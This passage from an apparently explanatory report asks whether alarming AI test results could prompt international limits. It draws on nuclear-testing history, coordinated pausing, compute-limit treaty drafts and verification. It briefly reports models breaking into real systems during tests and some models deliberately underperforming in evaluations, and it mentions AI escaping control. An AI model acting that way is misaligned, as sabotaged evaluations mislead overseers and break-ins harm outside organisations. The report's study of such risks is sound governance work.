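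Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main theories. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found a way to attack widely used elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Elliptic curves are one of the two main families of encryption on the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. An attack can be faster than any earlier one and still be too slow to use. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

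Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, argues that the secrecy is harmful because organisations that do not know what is at risk may rush the change, which would cost more and could take important systems offline. He also thinks NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust an agency whose work includes breaking codes. He asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

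### A pause in research

The discovery also appears to have led to a limit on testing. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work had almost stopped in November.

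The sources said the NSA had also drafted rules for future work. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency would see significant code-breaking results first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export and use of strong encryption and largely failed.

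OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. Soghoian expects the effort to fail, because foreign companies could do the same work and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". According to one source, the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this area.

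In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Pausing an AI test leaves the weaknesses in the encryption in place, whereas cancelling a nuclear explosion prevents its fallout.

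The link between the discoveries and the advice on encryption is very clear, because the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries and told operators to move faster in the same notice. The evidence for the research pause is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and the NSA did not respond to Reuters. Only a small group knows which algorithms are affected, so outsiders cannot judge how far the result departed from what experts expected.

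### What states did together

Governments cooperated on these results mainly by sharing information and issuing warnings. The Five Eyes partners published their joint warning in June, and the United States briefed Britain on the cryptographic discovery before the public knew the details. The European Commission acted alone under EU law in response to incidents at two American companies. The NSA's reported request covered only American companies.

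None of these responses was an agreement between states to limit what developers may build or test, and none involved both the United States and China.

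## Could an AI test result lead to international limits?

In late September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. AI companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, but the timing alone does not show that those results led to the channel.

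Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants the channel to let each country quickly alert the other when one of its models is involved in a serious incident, but the channel does not limit what anyone may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also hoped the two countries would exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

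### How a result could lead to a limit

Governments find it hard to act on a danger that nobody has seen. Fallout became a public issue within weeks of the Castle Bravo test because 23 fishermen came home sick. An AI test could have a similar effect before anyone is hurt, because a minister can grasp a report that a particular model broke into a particular network more easily than a forecast about future systems.

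A shock can also widen the range of policies that governments will consider. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the years just after 1945, when American officials proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and by about 1951 the opportunity had passed.

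Because the opportunity to act after a surprising test result is short, supporters of AI limits want governments to agree in advance on how they should respond to a bad one. The American government had no such plan after the Bravo test, and it studied a moratorium for less than three months before deciding against it. If governments had agreed on thresholds for AI, they would still argue about whether a model had crossed one, but they would not have to negotiate the consequences during a crisis.

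Governments can respond to a warning much more easily when they have a response ready. When AI companies disclosed cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, replacement standards already existed, so the American government could simply tell operators to adopt them faster.

### Pausing after a failed test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the capability and taken adequate precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

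Unlike a general ban, this would stop work only when there was evidence of danger. Because everyone would pause together, a developer that reported a bad result would not immediately fall behind its competitors.

Companies have since made weaker promises of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" at 25 per cent, partly because the company does not say precisely what would trigger a pause.

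The closest real example may be the pause in AI-powered cryptography research that the National Security Agency reportedly requested. But the companies had not agreed on a threshold beforehand, and foreign developers could continue such research.

A scheme in which one failure stops everyone is also sensitive to false alarms. Suppose ten developers each test four models a year, and a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

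1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87 per cent

With an error rate of 1 per cent, it would still be 33 per cent. Testers could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before declaring a failure, but they would then miss more dangerous models. An independent second test would help but would delay the response.

### Why a result might not be enough

An atmospheric nuclear explosion spreads debris that other countries can collect. Japanese scientists could analyse the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* and publish their findings without American permission. The records of an AI test are stored on the developer's computers. A foreign government that doubts a published result, or suspects that a company is hiding one, needs access to the model or the records to check.

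The company also has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to interpret a borderline score generously, if a failed test would stop its work. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes were. Government ownership does not solve the problem, though, since the Atomic Energy Commission played down the dangers of its own tests.

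Tests can also miss an ability, and some models have deliberately done worse during evaluations. Even an accurate result may not settle an argument. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists studied the same seismic records and disagreed along national lines. A result that threatened to stop a country's leading AI company would probably be at least as contentious.

Alarming results can also make a technology more attractive. Bravo strengthened the military case for testing because it showed that the weapon worked. A model that can break into foreign networks is useful to the intelligence services of the government that would have to restrict it. Commercial interests in AI are also much larger than those affected by some earlier agreements. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, about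 $10 billion, with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures a market and the other a company's value, but the difference is very large.

The most serious danger might come without clear warning. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Governments had years to change their policies after Bravo, but they might not have that chance after a mistake with superintelligence.

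Not all experts accept this argument. McNamara notes that some see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence and worry more about failures in systems such as national infrastructure. If they are right, smaller accidents could provide warnings, and waiting for test results would be less risky.

### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Hatz collects the main objections to using nuclear history as a guide to AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do most of the work on AI. Software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

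She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments have considered similar ones before. A nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is also worth knowing about.

This is a good defence of studying the history, but it does not show that a shock would lead to an AI treaty. The differences between nuclear testing and AI matter more for that question. In 1963, governments could ban open-air nuclear explosions without taking away anything their citizens used, but a limit on AI would also hold back software that people want for work and medicine.

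The role of private companies is a weaker objection, because governments have often restricted their own industries to comply with treaties. For example, the United States passed a law in 1998 requiring its companies to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

McNamara thinks governments could borrow another idea from the Cold War, in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk and then tries to persuade its rivals to do the same. In June 1963, for example, Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. McNamara considers the European Union the most likely to try this with AI, because it cares less about military advantage and lags behind the United States and China. But its lag also weakens the idea, since a European pause would not slow the leading developers.

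### When disasters have led to agreements

Accidents in other fields suggest what else has to be in place. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Five conditions made this easier:

- **Institutions.** The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and could draft a treaty. The Soviet Union was a member.
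- **Attribution.** The radioactive material had clearly come from one Soviet reactor.
- **Cross-border harm.** It had contaminated much of Europe.
- **Political alignment.** Other governments were pressing for action, and the Soviet leadership had begun to favour more openness.
- **Ready solutions.** Rules on warning and assistance were fairly easy to write and did not require anyone to give up nuclear power.

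The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania caused no significant harm abroad. It led to reforms in the United States but not to a treaty. The 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, but scientists had first warned of the danger in 1974. By the time they found the hole, the United Nations had already done much of the diplomatic work, and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell.

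These conditions come from a small number of famous cases, and they overlap. Meeting them does not guarantee a treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had a clear source, and the same agency was available to respond, but governments agreed only to a non-binding plan.

The table applies the five conditions to two nuclear tests and two sets of AI results. It adds a sixth question, whether a limit could remove the shared harm while letting development continue, as moving nuclear tests underground did.

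| Question | Castle Bravo (1954) | Starfish Prime (1962) | Mythos Preview (2026) | Break-ins during AI tests (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a suitable institution? | Weak. Talks that included a test ban began in 1955 | Yes. Governments were negotiating in Geneva | Weak. National testers, but no shared body with authority | Partly. The EU had a regulator, but there was no global one |
| Was the cause clear? | Yes | Yes for most of the damaged satellites | Yes, but experts disputed the size of the advance | Yes, though one company took months to find an incident |
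| Did it cause harm across borders? | Yes, in the Marshall Islands and to Japanese fishermen | A little. One satellite was partly British | No. The result was a warning of possible harm | Some harm to outside organisations |
| Were the main powers' interests aligned? | No | Not until the following year | No | Perhaps on safer testing |
| Was a solution ready? | No | Yes. Test lower down or underground | For a company, yes. Restrict access | Yes. Isolate the tests |
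| Could development continue without the shared harm? | Not yet | Yes | Only in part | Yes |

Bravo had a clear cause and foreign victims, but the main powers disagreed and had no workable solution. Over the next nine years, they reached agreement and found a workable solution. Starfish Prime met more of the conditions, but there is no good evidence that it contributed to the treaty.

Mythos Preview is the weakest case for a treaty because its tests harmed no one abroad and its developer could respond without help from any government. The break-ins are a stronger case because they harmed outsiders and the remedy is simple, but that remedy would mainly make testing safer.

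### Is there an equivalent of going underground?

Underground testing let the nuclear powers end most of the fallout without giving up new weapons. AI developers can guard against break-ins in much the same way, by running dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection and having someone outside the company confirm that they are offline. Governments could probably agree to require this fairly easily, since no developer gains from accidentally attacking strangers.

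Like the 1963 treaty, that rule would protect outsiders from the tests but let developers keep improving what they were testing, so models could become just as capable.

Mythos Preview is harder to deal with this way, because the danger would come from people using the model. Restricting access gives defenders time to repair their software, and safeguards can block some misuse later. Both measures lose much of their value once other developers have similar models. Neither measure can undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone with a copy can keep using the model. Hatz reports that other researchers see no direct nuclear parallel to this problem.

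If MIRI's argument is right, superintelligence has no safe equivalent of underground nuclear testing. The danger would come from the system's ability, so a company could create that danger in a sealed laboratory without releasing anything. A rule that ended visible accidents might weaken support for stronger limits, much as the 1963 treaty eased public pressure for a comprehensive test ban.

### Why draft treaties limit computing power

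*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement by MIRI researchers, proposes limits that would not depend on a bad test result. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that developers could use to train a model.

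The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and developers could do smaller runs without approval. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. If governments waited for a test to reveal a dangerous ability, the model would already exist, and they would have to control its use as well as any further training. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world and give states time to build secret data centres.

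Test results would still matter under the draft. If inspectors saw worrying abilities during a run they were monitoring, the coalition's technical body could order the developer to pause that run, and could also pause a class of similar runs.

Inspectors can check a limit on computing power partly by keeping track of chips. Under the draft, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. To reach the banned level they would need

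10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. They could reach the lower threshold in about a week.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 limit on the yield of underground nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical limit, but the proposed AI limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much stricter. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed limit.

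A fixed limit would also become less effective as developers found better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over nine years, the time between Bravo and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the same trend would reduce the computing power required by a factor of

3^9 ≈ 20,000

For this reason, the draft would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. This ban may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

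*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also focuses on computing power and proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that would block training runs above a critical threshold. Such controls could make a pause easier to enforce, but governments would still have to agree to use them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Without global enforcement, a pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

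### How inspectors could check, and why better monitoring might not help

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 uses as much as a sizeable town. Scher thinks that roughly three factories make the main component of most AI chips, which would make new chips fairly easy to track. Small groups of existing chips would be much harder to find.

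Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. They could repeat a small part of a declared job and check that they got the same result. They could restrict the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs need those groups to exchange a lot of data. The chips could also record their work, but current ones are not secure enough to resist tampering by a government. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that such problems might be no harder than those nuclear inspectors had already managed, if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

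Daley argues that better technology could still make an agreement harder to reach. The data that show whether a country is keeping to a limit can also reveal how quickly it could expand its AI work, where it is short of equipment, and which sites support its military. As analysis improves, a rival can learn more from the same data, including data it collected years earlier.

A country that fears spying will share less, which will make its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

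The test-ban talks show that disputes over inspections can block an agreement but do not have to. Soviet fear that inspections would be used for spying helped prevent a comprehensive ban, but better research on earthquakes also helped the West ask for fewer inspections. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by relying on detection from a distance, which would be harder with AI. Satellites can find a large AI data centre but cannot show whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

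Daley proposes monitoring systems that would separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected country check what the systems collected and kept. He also wants scientists from both sides to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin. An international group of experts did similar work on nuclear testing for two decades before the 1996 test-ban treaty, but AI is changing too quickly for governments to wait that long.

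He thinks a more modest agreement is plausible, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and monitor each other's. Both might accept this to avoid surprises. It would appeal much less to a country that expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage.

### How the limits would end

Governments may also refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot see how it would end, because limiting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that they have rules for how a country can leave, but none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

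Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on computing power. A fixed end date is clear, but developers could spend the final months preparing to resume, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 test series during the moratorium. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the limits would have kept developers from building the most powerful systems. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its conclusions.

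He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that developers and governments had to meet before the limits could rise. The conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

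Under this plan, any country could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, one month more than the 1963 treaty requires. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre had taken about that long. He wanted the parties to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

Finke also considers whether governments could limit abilities directly, for example by banning models that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. A model's legality would depend on its test results. In principle, governments would not need a separate rule for relaxing such a ban, because it would cover only dangerous models. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not get around, so he still favours limits that inspectors can verify more easily.
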